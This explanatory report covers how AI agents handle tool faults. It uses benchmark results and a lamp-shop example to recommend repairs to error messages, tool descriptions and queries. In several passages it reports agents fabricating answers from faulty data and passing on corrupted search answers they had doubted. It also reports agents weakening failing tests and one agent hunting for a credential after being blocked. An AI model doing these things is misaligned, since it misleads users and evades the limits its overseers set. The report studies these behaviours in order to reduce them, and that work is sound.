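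In failed runs with blocked tools, 71% of the unproductive calls came after the agent's search had already returned a tool that would have moved the task forward. So adding a backup tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will switch to it. A deployer who pays for a second stock service should check that the agent uses it when the main one is down, or have the harness make the switch.

Iannillo and colleagues identify Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026) as the work closest to theirs. It tests agents under timeouts, rate limits and changes to data formats, but it lacks their control over how long a fault lasts. That control matters a great deal when comparing these results with the much more reassuring ones from Princeton.

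### When a retry clears the fault

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that counted wrong refunds in simulated customer service, also injected faults into the tools of their 15 models. They used 26 airline-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench and 165 general research tasks from one called GAIA, which involve web pages, files and code. They set the probability of a fault at 0.2 per call and measured fault robustness as a ratio:

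**R_fault = min(accuracy under faults / normal accuracy, 1)**

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 57% under faults scores 0.95. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that happens to do better under faults gets no extra credit.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study, 12 of the 15 agents score 0.95 or higher. Eight of them score the maximum of 1.00, and the lowest of the 15 scores 0.81. The group also tested changes to the format of tools and data, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. Scores on that test ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and nine agents scored at least 0.95.

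A fault probability of 0.2 sounds severe, but the agents may have met far fewer faults than that. The written description says that the agent may retry a failed call up to three times. In the code printed with it, the injector does the retrying itself before the agent sees anything. These hidden retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the code ran as printed, a fault reached the agent only when all three retries failed:

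0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The agent sees faults in 2.1% of calls, almost the same as the 2% in the worked example. The fault rate affects how much recovery the scores imply. For a 15-call task at this fault rate, a ratio of 0.95 requires the agent to recover from about 84% of the faults it sees, which is respectable. If 20% of calls were really faulty from the agent's point of view, the same ratio would require it to recover from about 98% of them, which would be remarkable. The study doesn't say that its tasks take 15 calls, so these figures are illustrative, but the contrast holds for other task lengths.

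The faults that did reach the agent were also easy to handle. About 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which are easy to notice. Each call had an independent chance of failing, so an agent that tried again had about a 98% chance of getting through. The tests did not include a service that stays down for the whole task. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only a limited range of real disruptions and leave out changes such as database migrations and new versions of a service.

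The ratio has two further weaknesses as a guide to deployment. It can make poor agents look good, because a fault can't spoil a task that the agent would have failed anyway. The agent with the lowest accuracy on Princeton's dashboard solves only 16.7% of tasks but still has a fault score of 1.00. A ratio near 1 can also hide losses that matter to a business. If the lamp shop's agent normally completes 800 tasks a week, a score of 0.95 means 40 more failures, and the ratio doesn't show whether those are handovers or wrong refunds.

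### Reconciling the results

Dividing each experiment's result under faults by its result without faults puts the experiments on roughly the same scale. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and one experiment used a graded score, while the others counted correct answers.

| Experiment | Faults | What still worked | Normal result | Result under faults | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
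| Rabanser and colleagues, 15 models | Mostly loud, and a new call usually worked | The same tool, on a retry | 17% to 80% correct, depending on the agent | Reported only as a ratio | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Persistent, loud and quiet | About one other route | 51.90% correct | About 30% | 0.58 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4, harder setting | Persistent, loud and quiet | Only the longest route | 51.90% correct | 11.36% | 0.22 |
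| Iannillo and colleagues, two models | Almost all persistent, on every tool | Mainly the model's own knowledge | 8.08 out of 10 | 3.23 out of 10 | 0.40 |

How long the fault lasts and what still works probably explain most of the spread. Agents do well when they only need to repeat the same call. They do much worse when they have to recognise that a tool has permanently failed and build a different plan, and worse still when the new plan is longer. The last row is an exception, since agents with no working tools kept more of their score than GPT-5.4 did on its longest route. Partial credit is a likely reason. PlanBench-XL scores the final answer as right or wrong, whereas the MCP-Injector grader gave points for incomplete answers and for some that came from memory.

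The kind of fault seems to matter more than the choice of model. The two gpt-oss models are small compared with commercial ones, which could explain part of the MCP-Injector result. But the Princeton set includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and most of its agents were still near the ceiling. GPT-5.4 is newer than most models in that set, yet it lost nearly half its accuracy with one route left. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks a weak agent can solve are probably shorter and so expose it to fewer faults.

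The scoring also affects how much a deployer should worry about each number. In one MCP-Injector run, the agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent did a set of unit conversions without calling any tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A company would often prefer the first behaviour, particularly if the question were about a customer's balance. When Iannillo and colleagues stopped giving credit for answers backed by little or no tool evidence, the fall in task fulfilment grew from 58% to 63%.

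Equally accurate agents can do very different amounts of damage when they fail. Liu and colleagues examined how runs failed when tools were blocked. GPT-5.4 ended 81% of its failures by reporting that it couldn't determine the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ended 72% of its failures with a wrong value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly kept searching until the run ended. At the lamp shop, the first kind of failure sends a case to a clerk, the second may send a refund to the wrong account, and the third increases the computing bill. Under the earlier formula for expected damage, GPT-5.4 could be the cheapest of the three to deploy even if it completed fewer tasks, because most of its failures are of the first kind.

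These results suggest using a high recovery rate in the opening estimate for brief, loud faults, perhaps 80% or more, and a much lower one for outages. If 9.6% of tasks hit an outage and the agent recovers 58% of them, as GPT-5.4 did with one route left, outages cause about 4% of tasks to fail. If it recovers only 22%, they cause about 7.5% to fail. These recovery rates come from a benchmark with an unusually large number of tools and aren't forecasts for a particular shop, where the rate may be zero because there is no second route.

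### Will better models solve the problem?

There is a reasonable case that better models will reduce these failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed a task would have no reliability problem left to measure. They also found that robustness generally improves with model size, and that on GAIA it has improved over successive releases. The choice of model also mattered in PlanBench-XL under normal conditions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25 percentage points above GPT-5.4 with the same tools and the same clutter. Many of the failures with blocked tools came from poor choices among tools already found, so a model that chooses better should recover more often.

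The Princeton group replies that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that people keep giving them harder work. Until that changes, two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, with one failing on a known set of tasks and the other failing unpredictably. The group's best-known finding is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has climbed. This is weaker evidence on faults than it may seem, because it rests largely on agents giving different results on repeated runs and misjudging their chances of success. Most models already scored near the maximum on fault robustness, so they had little room to improve.

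The title of the MCP-Injector paper also claims that "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The larger model kept no more of its normal score under faults than the smaller one (p = 0.96), and it finished slightly fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%. But the data are compatible with a difference of almost 0.4 in either direction, on a scale where 1 means keeping the full normal score. The two models also scored about the same with working tools (8.37 and 8.13 on the runs they completed), so the experiment provides little evidence about whether better models cope better with faults.

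The same experiment offers weak evidence that the harness matters. Agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost about 0.9 points less than those using the benchmark's own harness and about 0.8 points less than those using OpenAI's toolkit. The first difference is barely statistically significant and the second isn't significant. Agents using the benchmark's own harness also made more calls and so met more faults. Iannillo and colleagues reasonably call the evidence suggestive. The harness still deserves a deployer's attention, since changing how it presents errors is much easier than waiting for a new model.

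Relying on better models alone is unwise, partly because some faults remove information that no amount of intelligence can replace. If the stock service is down and there is no other record of what is on the shelf, even the best possible agent can only report that the stock level is unavailable. A stronger model can recover more often where a retry or another route would work, but elsewhere it can at most keep the losses from failure small.

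The other is that companies tend to give stronger models longer tasks. Suppose a new model raises recovery from 80% to 90%, and the company responds by lengthening its tasks from 15 calls to 30. With the same 2% fault rate, the share of tasks ruined by faults is 0.2% per call over 30 calls, or about 6%, the same as before. The company gets more work done per task, but the same proportion of tasks fail, and each failure may now leave more half-finished actions to clean up.

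None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, the models that companies are now choosing between. The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and according to its dashboard, the group had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The newest models in PlanBench-XL are GPT-5.4 and Gemini models of the same generation as those in the Princeton study, and its detailed analysis of blocked tools leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in normal conditions. The current models may well recover from persistent faults more often than GPT-5.4 did, but a deployer who wants a recovery rate for one of them will have to measure it, preferably with the tools and faults that the agent will encounter in use.

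## Inspecting and repairing the environment before deployment

Before measuring how well an agent recovers from faults, a deployer can fix some of them, and those repairs remain in place when the company changes models. The deployer starts with an inspection, because they need to know which systems the agent uses before they can repair them.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The list should cover everything the agent could read or change, including things nobody intended it to use. The lamp shop gave its agent three tools, but the machine running it may also have a command line, saved passwords, shared folders and an internet connection. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

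Agents often bypass the tools that developers attach. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared seven harnesses on one software task, reports that only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. In *CodeCompass* (2026), coding agents ignored a tool for tracing dependencies between files in 58% of 88 trials. A list of attached tools doesn't reliably show what an agent will use. It's better to log in as the agent, on the machine where it will run, and check which systems respond. The inspection should also cover written material and cached data.

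### What to record about each system

For each item on the list, the inspector should find out five things:

1. Who owns it. This should be a named person who can repair the system and will warn the agent's team before changing it. If nobody owns it, the agent shouldn't depend on it for anything expensive.
2. How often it has failed. Logs and support tickets show the loud faults. To find quiet ones, somebody has to compare a sample of records with reality, such as 100 stock counts with the shelves. Even if all 100 match, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.
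3. What it returns when it fails. The inspector should make it fail in staging and read exactly what reaches the model.
4. How old its data are. One test is to change a record and time how long the tool takes to return the new value. The time printed on a reply may only be the time of the reply.
5. Whether staging and production can be confused. The inspector should look only at the names, addresses and credentials that the agent sees, and try to tell which system is which. Staging should also reject a production credential, and the reverse.

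For the third item, Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, used three simple probes that a deployer can copy: call a tool that doesn't exist, send the wrong type of data to a read-only tool, and send a well-formed value that matches nothing, such as order 99999999. Mehan got 21 failures from ten public servers. In three of them, the result described a failure in its text but wasn't flagged as an error, so a harness that checks only the error flag would have counted them as successes. These probes can't trigger timeouts, rate limits or half-finished payments, the cases where repeating a call is most dangerous. A deployer has to produce those in staging, for instance by cutting the connection after the payment service has received a request.

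Bug reports can only partly replace this testing. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, classified 407 closed bug reports from projects that offer MCP servers. Only 18 of the 419 labels they assigned were for faults in handling a tool's results (some reports got more than one label). But two-thirds of the server developers they surveyed had encountered such faults, more than for any other type. The reports also include cases where a tool logged an operation as successful although nothing had changed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) likewise finds that many confirmed faults produce structurally valid responses, and suggests using its categories as a review checklist.

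### Ranking the repairs

Here is what the lamp shop's inspection might produce, with invented entries:

| System | Owner | Fault history | Result when it fails | Age of data | Staging and production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count | Warehouse contractor | About 10 wrong counts a week | The last stored count, with no warning | Up to a day | No staging copy |
| Refund service | Payment company | One timeout a week | A timeout, whether or not it paid | Current | Credentials look identical |
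| Refund rule | Nobody | Wrong since March | The old rule | Seven months | Does not apply |
| Order lookup | Sales team | Two brief outages in 90 days | A clear error | Current | Clearly labelled |

The shop can now estimate a weekly loss for each weakness. If six of the ten wrong stock counts lead to a false promise at $50 each, stock errors cost $300 a week. If the old refund rule causes two improper $50 refunds, it costs $100. If the agent repeats a refund after one timeout in five, timeouts cost $10. If somebody confuses the two payment credentials once in two years and a trial run pays out $10,000 of real money, the loss averages about $96 a week.

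The shop should rename the credentials first, even though the stock count ranks highest on these averages. The credentials could cause by far the largest single loss, the estimate of once in two years is little more than a guess, and renaming them takes ten minutes. Next the shop should correct the refund rule and appoint an owner for it, which might take an hour, and then start on the stock count, which may take weeks. It can leave the order lookup for later.

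The new names should make a mistake visible when the agent acts. A volume name like `orders-production` is better than a string of random characters, and a refund tool's result should also include the word "production". A name doesn't prevent a deletion, so the shop needs restricted permissions as well.

### Error messages that an agent can use

A useful error message explains what failed, whether trying again can help, and what the agent should do next. Many existing messages are written for developers rather than agents. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of the 67 suggested next steps for credential errors, 62 required a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, none of which an agent can use if it can only call tools.

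They then replayed tasks from a public benchmark of tool use up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. They tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the average share of tasks that the agents still completed.

| Error message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
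| The cause and a step written for developers (run a command, or wait) | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

When a login expired, the agents could have used a login tool they had used earlier in the conversation, but many gave up when the message included an instruction to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra fell the most, from 75% when the message gave only the cause to 6% with the instruction, while the older GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions. This fits OpenAI's description of Astra, but it remains a conjecture because the evidence covers only five models from one company.

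The rate-limit column needs more caution because the experiment didn't enforce any wait, so the repeated call always succeeded immediately. On a real service an immediate retry would often fail, and an agent without a clock has no way to wait, so the harness should handle the delay. The wording of the error message matters less when the agent itself made the mistake. When it had left out a required field or used the wrong unit, the recovery rate under every message was within four percentage points of the rate under "Operation failed."

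Stopping is also sometimes the right response. When Astra gave up, it usually asked the user to sign in, which costs a shop far less than PocketOS's agent did when it went looking for another credential. A message should therefore offer a repair only if the agent is allowed to make it, and otherwise direct the agent to a person. For the refund timeout, the lamp shop could write:

*The refund service timed out and may already have paid order 4417. Do not send the refund again. Call `get_refund_status` for order 4417. If that fails too, pass the case to a clerk.*

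In *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak recommends sorting every tool's errors into at least three classes (retryable, not retryable, and needing human review) and assigning the class in the code around the tool rather than in the prompt. This is an opinion piece built on composite examples, but the advice is sensible because a program can act on a class without interpreting prose. Mehan found that MCP's standard format for failed results has no field for the class, the retry delay or whether the call is safe to repeat, so the team deploying the agent has to define these fields itself.

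The class alone may not be enough for the model. In a small test by Mehan, adding a code for the cause didn't help two small models choose the right response, but stating the recommended action helped both considerably. The second result partly measures whether a model can copy an answer, but a deployer has no reason to withhold the recommended action.

A deployer who can't change a supplier's error messages can edit them before they reach the agent. Xu and Wu had a small model delete the suggested steps and keep the causes, which raised the recovery rate for the terminal-command message to 82%. Cleaning 949 messages cost nine cents. Xu and Wu advise against this for rate limits and missing permissions, where agents given only the cause mostly stopped.

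### Tool names and descriptions

A model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so a vague description can cause a mistake even when the tool works correctly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a share-price tool that told the agent to "use start and end" but never gave the names or format of those inputs. A model asked about last March requested several years of prices. Naming the inputs `start_date` and `end_date` and specifying their format fixed the problem.

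Hasan and colleagues had a language model grade the descriptions of 856 tools and found at least one defect in 97.1% of them. That figure is high mostly because their six-part standard is demanding. A more worrying result is that 56% of the descriptions did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

They also tested whether better descriptions help. Filling in every missing part raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but it increased the number of steps by 67% and made results worse in about one case in six. The extra steps matter more when tools are unreliable. In the earlier example of a 15-call task with 2% faults and 80% recovery, 67% more calls would bring the total to about 25 and raise the share of tasks ruined by faults from about 6% to 9.5%. That could cancel more than half of the gain, unless the benchmark's tools were already failing at a similar rate. Shorter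 descriptions often worked as well as full ones, and removing the examples caused no statistically detectable harm. A deployer should start with the purpose, the inputs and the limits, and add more only if a test shows a benefit.

Other experiments measured which tool a model picks, not whether it finishes the job. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), models chose a server with a complete description over equivalent competitors 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that editing a tool's description alone can drastically increase its use. So if the shop has an old stock tool with a polished description and a new one with a poor description, the agent may well prefer the old one. Removing the old tool is safer than trying to write a better description for the new one.

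Narrow tools leave less room for such mistakes. A general tool like `update_record` needs a long description and accepts many harmful inputs, while `mark_order_refunded` can be described in one sentence and takes only an order number. However, using narrow tools makes the tool list longer, and the list takes up space in the text the model reads. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) cites developers' complaints about standing instructions of about 11,700 tokens (word fragments), 40% of them about MCP. The agent should therefore have only the narrow tools its job requires.

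Formats also need to stay the same. If the warehouse contractor wants to rename "product" to "item", it should publish the change as a new version and keep the old version running until the shop has tested its agent on the new one. The description, the refund rule and any examples have to change on the same day, and each should include a date and an owner so a reader can tell whether it's current.

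### Worked example: a query that stops at 1,000 rows

Suppose the lamp shop has to recall a lamp that can overheat. The agent has to find everyone who bought one and email them a warning. It uses a tool called `query`, whose description is "Runs a query and returns the results", but the tool returns at most 1,000 rows, a limit somebody added years ago to protect the database.

There are 2,350 matching orders. The agent receives 1,000 of them in a well-formed list, sends 1,000 emails and reports that it has warned every customer. The other 1,350 customers get no warning. The round number might lead an agent to suspect that the list is incomplete, but a complete list could also have exactly 1,000 rows.

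The shop renames the tool `find_orders_production` and gives it a new description: "Returns orders from the live database, sorted by order number, up to 1,000 per call. If `complete` is false, more orders match." Each result now starts with a summary:

```
environment:    production
data_as_of:     2026-10-07 09:00 UTC
rows_returned:  1000
rows_matching:  2350
complete:       false
next_step:      call find_orders_production again
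                with after_order = 58210
```

The summary comes before the rows because some harnesses cut off long results, and a warning at the bottom would be lost first.

The tool can set `complete` without counting every match. It requests 1,001 rows from the database. If it gets all 1,001, there are more matches than it will return, so it drops the last row and marks the result incomplete. The total in `rows_matching` requires a separate count, which can be slow on a large table. If the count is too slow, the shop should leave the field out rather than guess.

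The next page starts after the last order number returned, 58210. If the tool instead skipped the first 1,000 rows, it would miss a customer whenever a clerk deleted an early order between two calls, because every later row would move up one place. Three calls return 1,000, 1,000 and 350 rows, with the last marked `complete: true`.

Before releasing the tool, the shop should try queries with 0, 999, 1,000 and 1,001 matches, since mistakes in this kind of code usually appear at the boundary. It should also disconnect the database and check that the tool returns an error rather than an empty list marked complete, which would mean that nobody bought the lamp.

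The agent can still ignore the summary. Xu and Wu's results are a reason to include the exact next call, but their tests covered failed calls, not partial results, so the shop needs to test this itself. For something as serious as a safety recall, the harness should fetch all the pages and block the mailing until it has the last one.

### Code, tests and set-up scripts

For a coding agent, the code it edits is part of the environment, and tangled code might mislead it. If the same calculation exists in three places, the agent may fix one copy and leave two wrong. A function's name may no longer fit what it does, or a comment may describe an earlier version of the code. Names are especially important because agents find their way around code largely by searching for words.

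In the best experiment so far, tidier code reduced a coding agent's work but made essentially no difference to its success. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of code bases that behaved identically but differed in tidiness, as measured by a program that flags poor style and structure. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. The agent passed 91.3% of hidden tests on the tidy code and 92.1% on the messy code. On the tidy code, it read 7% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

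Most of the saving came from tasks that involved several parts of a program. Tasks inside one very complex function saved almost no tokens, because the tidier version spread the same logic over more pieces. The change in token use on individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool used to define "clean", so the fact that they found no increase in success rate is more credible than a positive result would have been.

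In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had models tidy up 5,000 short Python programs and counted how often the changes broke something. Five mid-sized models broke programs less often when the code scored high on CodeHealth, a commercial measure of how easy code is for people to understand. The best of them broke 19% of high-scoring programs and 28% of low-scoring ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code showed no significant difference, but each was tested on only 1,000 programs, so the study could have missed a modest one.

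This is a correlation, since the healthy and unhealthy programs were different programs and the unhealthy ones may have been harder. Some of the researchers also work for CodeScene, which sells the measure. Together, the two studies suggest that messy code is a hazard for weaker models and mainly an expense for stronger ones. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by agents, also concerns expense, but its main analysis doesn't adjust for the size of the files the agents read.

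Trivedi and Schmitt's reassuring result applies to code with a working set-up. Every run started in a prepared container with the necessary programs installed, and the researchers had tested both versions of the code. Many companies can't give an agent such a set-up, and neither experiment shows what happens without one.

An agent treats a failed test as evidence that its change was wrong. If a project has 50 tests that each fail at random in 1% of runs, at least one will fail in 39% of runs of the full set, even if the code is perfect (1 − 0.99^50). The agent may then undo a correct change, try to repair code that was fine, or weaken the test until it passes. The simplest inspection is to run the full set of tests 20 times on unchanged code. Any test that passes on some runs and fails on others is unreliable, and the team should fix it or hide it from the agent until it is fixed. Twenty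 runs will expose only about a fifth of the tests that fail 1% of the time, so the team also has to keep watching for unreliable tests afterwards.

A broken set-up script has a similar effect. The agent may install a different version of a missing component, get the program running, and then test its work on something that doesn't match production. In Taraghi and colleagues' bug reports, 49 of the 419 labels were for missing, outdated or incompatible dependencies. The remedy is to run the script on an empty machine, fix whatever fails, and save the working commands in a file. Trivedi and Schmitt began building their paired code bases this way. One agent got the project to compile and recorded the commands for later agents.

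### What surveys show about a firm's platform

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses. The full report, Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), attributes the greatest returns from AI to clear workflows, well-aligned teams and the quality of the internal platform, which is the set of shared tools a company's programmers use to build, test and release software.

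The conclusion is plausible and fits the evidence on individual tools, but a survey can't establish it. Companies with good platforms probably also have better engineers and bigger budgets. The respondents answered in mid-2025 about AI assistance in general, which for many meant a program that suggests code, not an agent working alone. Google also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells cloud platforms. The survey is a reasonable basis for inspecting the platform, but not for predicting how much a better one would reduce an agent's failures.

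### When a repair is not worth its cost

A repair is worth making if it saves more than it costs, including upkeep, and if no cheaper arrangement would solve the problem. Suppose the lamp shop could pay $6,000 to have the stock tool show the age of each count, and that this would prevent half of the $300 weekly loss. The repair would pay for itself in 40 weeks, which is reasonable if the shop expects to keep the tool for years but not if the contractor plans to replace it at Christmas.

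For rare tasks, employing a person is often cheaper than repairing a system so that an agent can use it. If ten customers a week need an address changed in an old system that nobody understands, and a clerk on $30 an hour takes six minutes over each, the work costs $30 a week. An $8,000 repair would take more than five years to pay off, even if the agent cost nothing to run. The clerk may also know which of the old system's outputs to distrust.

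A fixed program is better than an agent when somebody can write down every step in advance. The lamp recall is such a task: find the orders, remove duplicate addresses and send one message to each customer. An ordinary program does this the same way every time, at almost no cost, and an agent would only add ways to fail. Without the repaired query, though, the program would have stopped at 1,000 rows, as the agent did. Such repairs benefit every user of the system, so the agent project shouldn't have to justify their whole cost.

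Cleaning up code only to help an agent is harder to justify. If the agent's bill is $2,000 a month and tidier code saves 7%, the company saves $140 a month, which pays for perhaps an hour or two of a programmer's time. The justification has to be that the cleanup also helps the people who read the code, or that the company plans to use a smaller model. A new MCP server may be unnecessary too. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, two harnesses without MCP completed every run in the main comparison using ordinary command-line tools. That finding covers only services that already have a mature command-line program, and a command line usually gives the agent more access than it needs.

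Pathak similarly concedes that the overhead of runtime safeguards may be too much for low-consequence internal tools that people supervise closely. An agent that drafts replies for a clerk to approve can manage with a mediocre stock tool, provided the clerk checks the stock. The shop should repeat the inspection before it lets the agent send replies without the clerk's approval.

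## Catching wrong results that arrive without an error

Even after repairs, some faults that raise no error will remain, such as the lamp shop's stock count of 3 for an empty shelf. The shop can rely on the agent to notice them, pay for a second model to review the agent's answers, or have the harness test each result before the agent reads it. The evidence favours tests in the harness, although some wrong values get past all three.

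### How often agents notice

Kraishan directly measured whether agents notice faults, using six models and 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. Each of the 1,920 trials contained at most one fault, and the tools worked normally afterwards. The loud faults, which made the call fail, were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. The quiet fault let the call succeed but altered the result, such as by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model that didn't know which trials contained faults then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

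Agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of trials and quiet faults, which arrive without an error, in 58.8%. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked, so they probably flagged some quiet faults by chance. If agents report problems at that background rate whether or not the result is correct, they detected only about 44% of quiet faults ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)), compared with 88% of loud ones.

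The background rate also rules out using the agent's complaints as an alarm. Suppose the lamp shop's 1,000 weekly tasks take 3,000 calls, of which 10 return a wrong result without an error. At Kraishan's rates, the agent would complain about 6 of the wrong results and about 800 of the correct ones.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no detectable difference in recovery. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and only the Qwen pair, taken alone, showed a clear difference in noticing. The judge also saw only what the agent said, so a fault that an agent detected but did not mention counted as unnoticed.

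The study's recovery figures don't measure whether the lamp shop's customers get correct answers. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. Runs with a quiet fault agreed 60.4% of the time, a difference well within chance, and only runs with a missing tool did clearly worse, at 39.9%. An agent that wrongly tells a customer there are three lamps in stock leaves the shop's database unchanged, so this measure would count it as recovered.

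### How a bad result becomes a false answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answer instead. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Tasks included adding up revenue and looking up a record, and each had a known answer and another way to reach it. They classed each answer as correct, as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable, or as a fabrication if it asserted wrong or unsupported values. The table shows the results of 2,100 runs with faults.

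| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A deployer who compared only how often they were correct would miss this more damaging difference.

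An agent can fabricate by this definition without making anything up. If it receives half the rows of a file and adds them correctly, it has still fabricated, because its total is wrong. Truncated or otherwise degraded data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs. The rates for the other eight faults ranged from 6.1% for a locked database to 16.4% for malformed output. The true figure for truncation is probably higher, because in about 100 of the 324 runs assigned to this fault, it never occurred or changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. If every fabrication came from the remaining runs, the rate among them would be 56%.

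An agent was much more likely to admit failure when it was denied permission. It honestly reported failure in 78.1% of those runs, fabricated an answer in 15.3%, and found the right answer in only 6.6%, at least while the researchers prevented it from changing the permission.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault type matters more than the model. This holds in their data, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so more than 90% comes from something else, such as the task or chance. Low percentages are normal when each run has a yes-or-no outcome, and a jump from 6% to 38% clearly matters to a business. But most of that jump comes from one fault, truncated data. The other eight faults span about 10 percentage points, half the range between the best and worst models. Deployers should pay particular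 attention to truncated data and still choose the model carefully.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues think agents accept faulty data the first time they see it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and base their answers on it. They call this "silent ingestion." The retry counts fit this explanation better than the idea that agents fabricate under pressure after repeated retries fail. With persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, while those that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7%.

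Truncated and malformed results don't look like failures, so the researchers also counted how often agents repeated the calls that returned them. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent did this at most once. This is only indirect evidence that agents accepted the bad results, because an agent that noticed the problem and switched to another tool would also make few repeat calls, and 72% of the 554 runs did not end in fabrication. Repeating a call would also have returned the same bad data.

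A second experiment provides better evidence because the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same.

| What the faulty call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

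Replacing partial data with a plain refusal mostly turned false answers into correct ones, presumably because the agent looked for another source. The share of honest failures hardly changed. A deployer may therefore gain more from blocking an incomplete result than from passing it on, even when most of its rows are accurate. The benefit depends on the agent. The refusal reduced fabrication from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the smallest model.

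*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in a simpler test. An agent had to fetch one value, such as an account balance, from a tool that always returned something unusable. When the result was marked as an error, the agent never invented a value or a false excuse. When the result was marked "ok" but contained "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, the agent invented a value or a false excuse 45.3% of the time. These figures come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under one set of instructions, but three other models showed the same failure.

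### Do newer models notice more?

Kraishan's models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Qwen3. Two of the four agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study were Llama 3.1 models from 2024. All of these are small or old by current standards, and both studies used artificial tasks with one planted fault each, so their percentages are not forecasts for a current model working in a real shop.

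Evidence on newer models suggests the problem is smaller but still serious. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Fourteen models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time on average. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. These four also gave up 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without searching. On one question, all fourteen models in the main test correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results.

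Yang and colleagues found reasoning logs in which the agent questioned the search result, or even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the corrupted answer without a warning. This is a different weakness from silent ingestion, and using a more attentive model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

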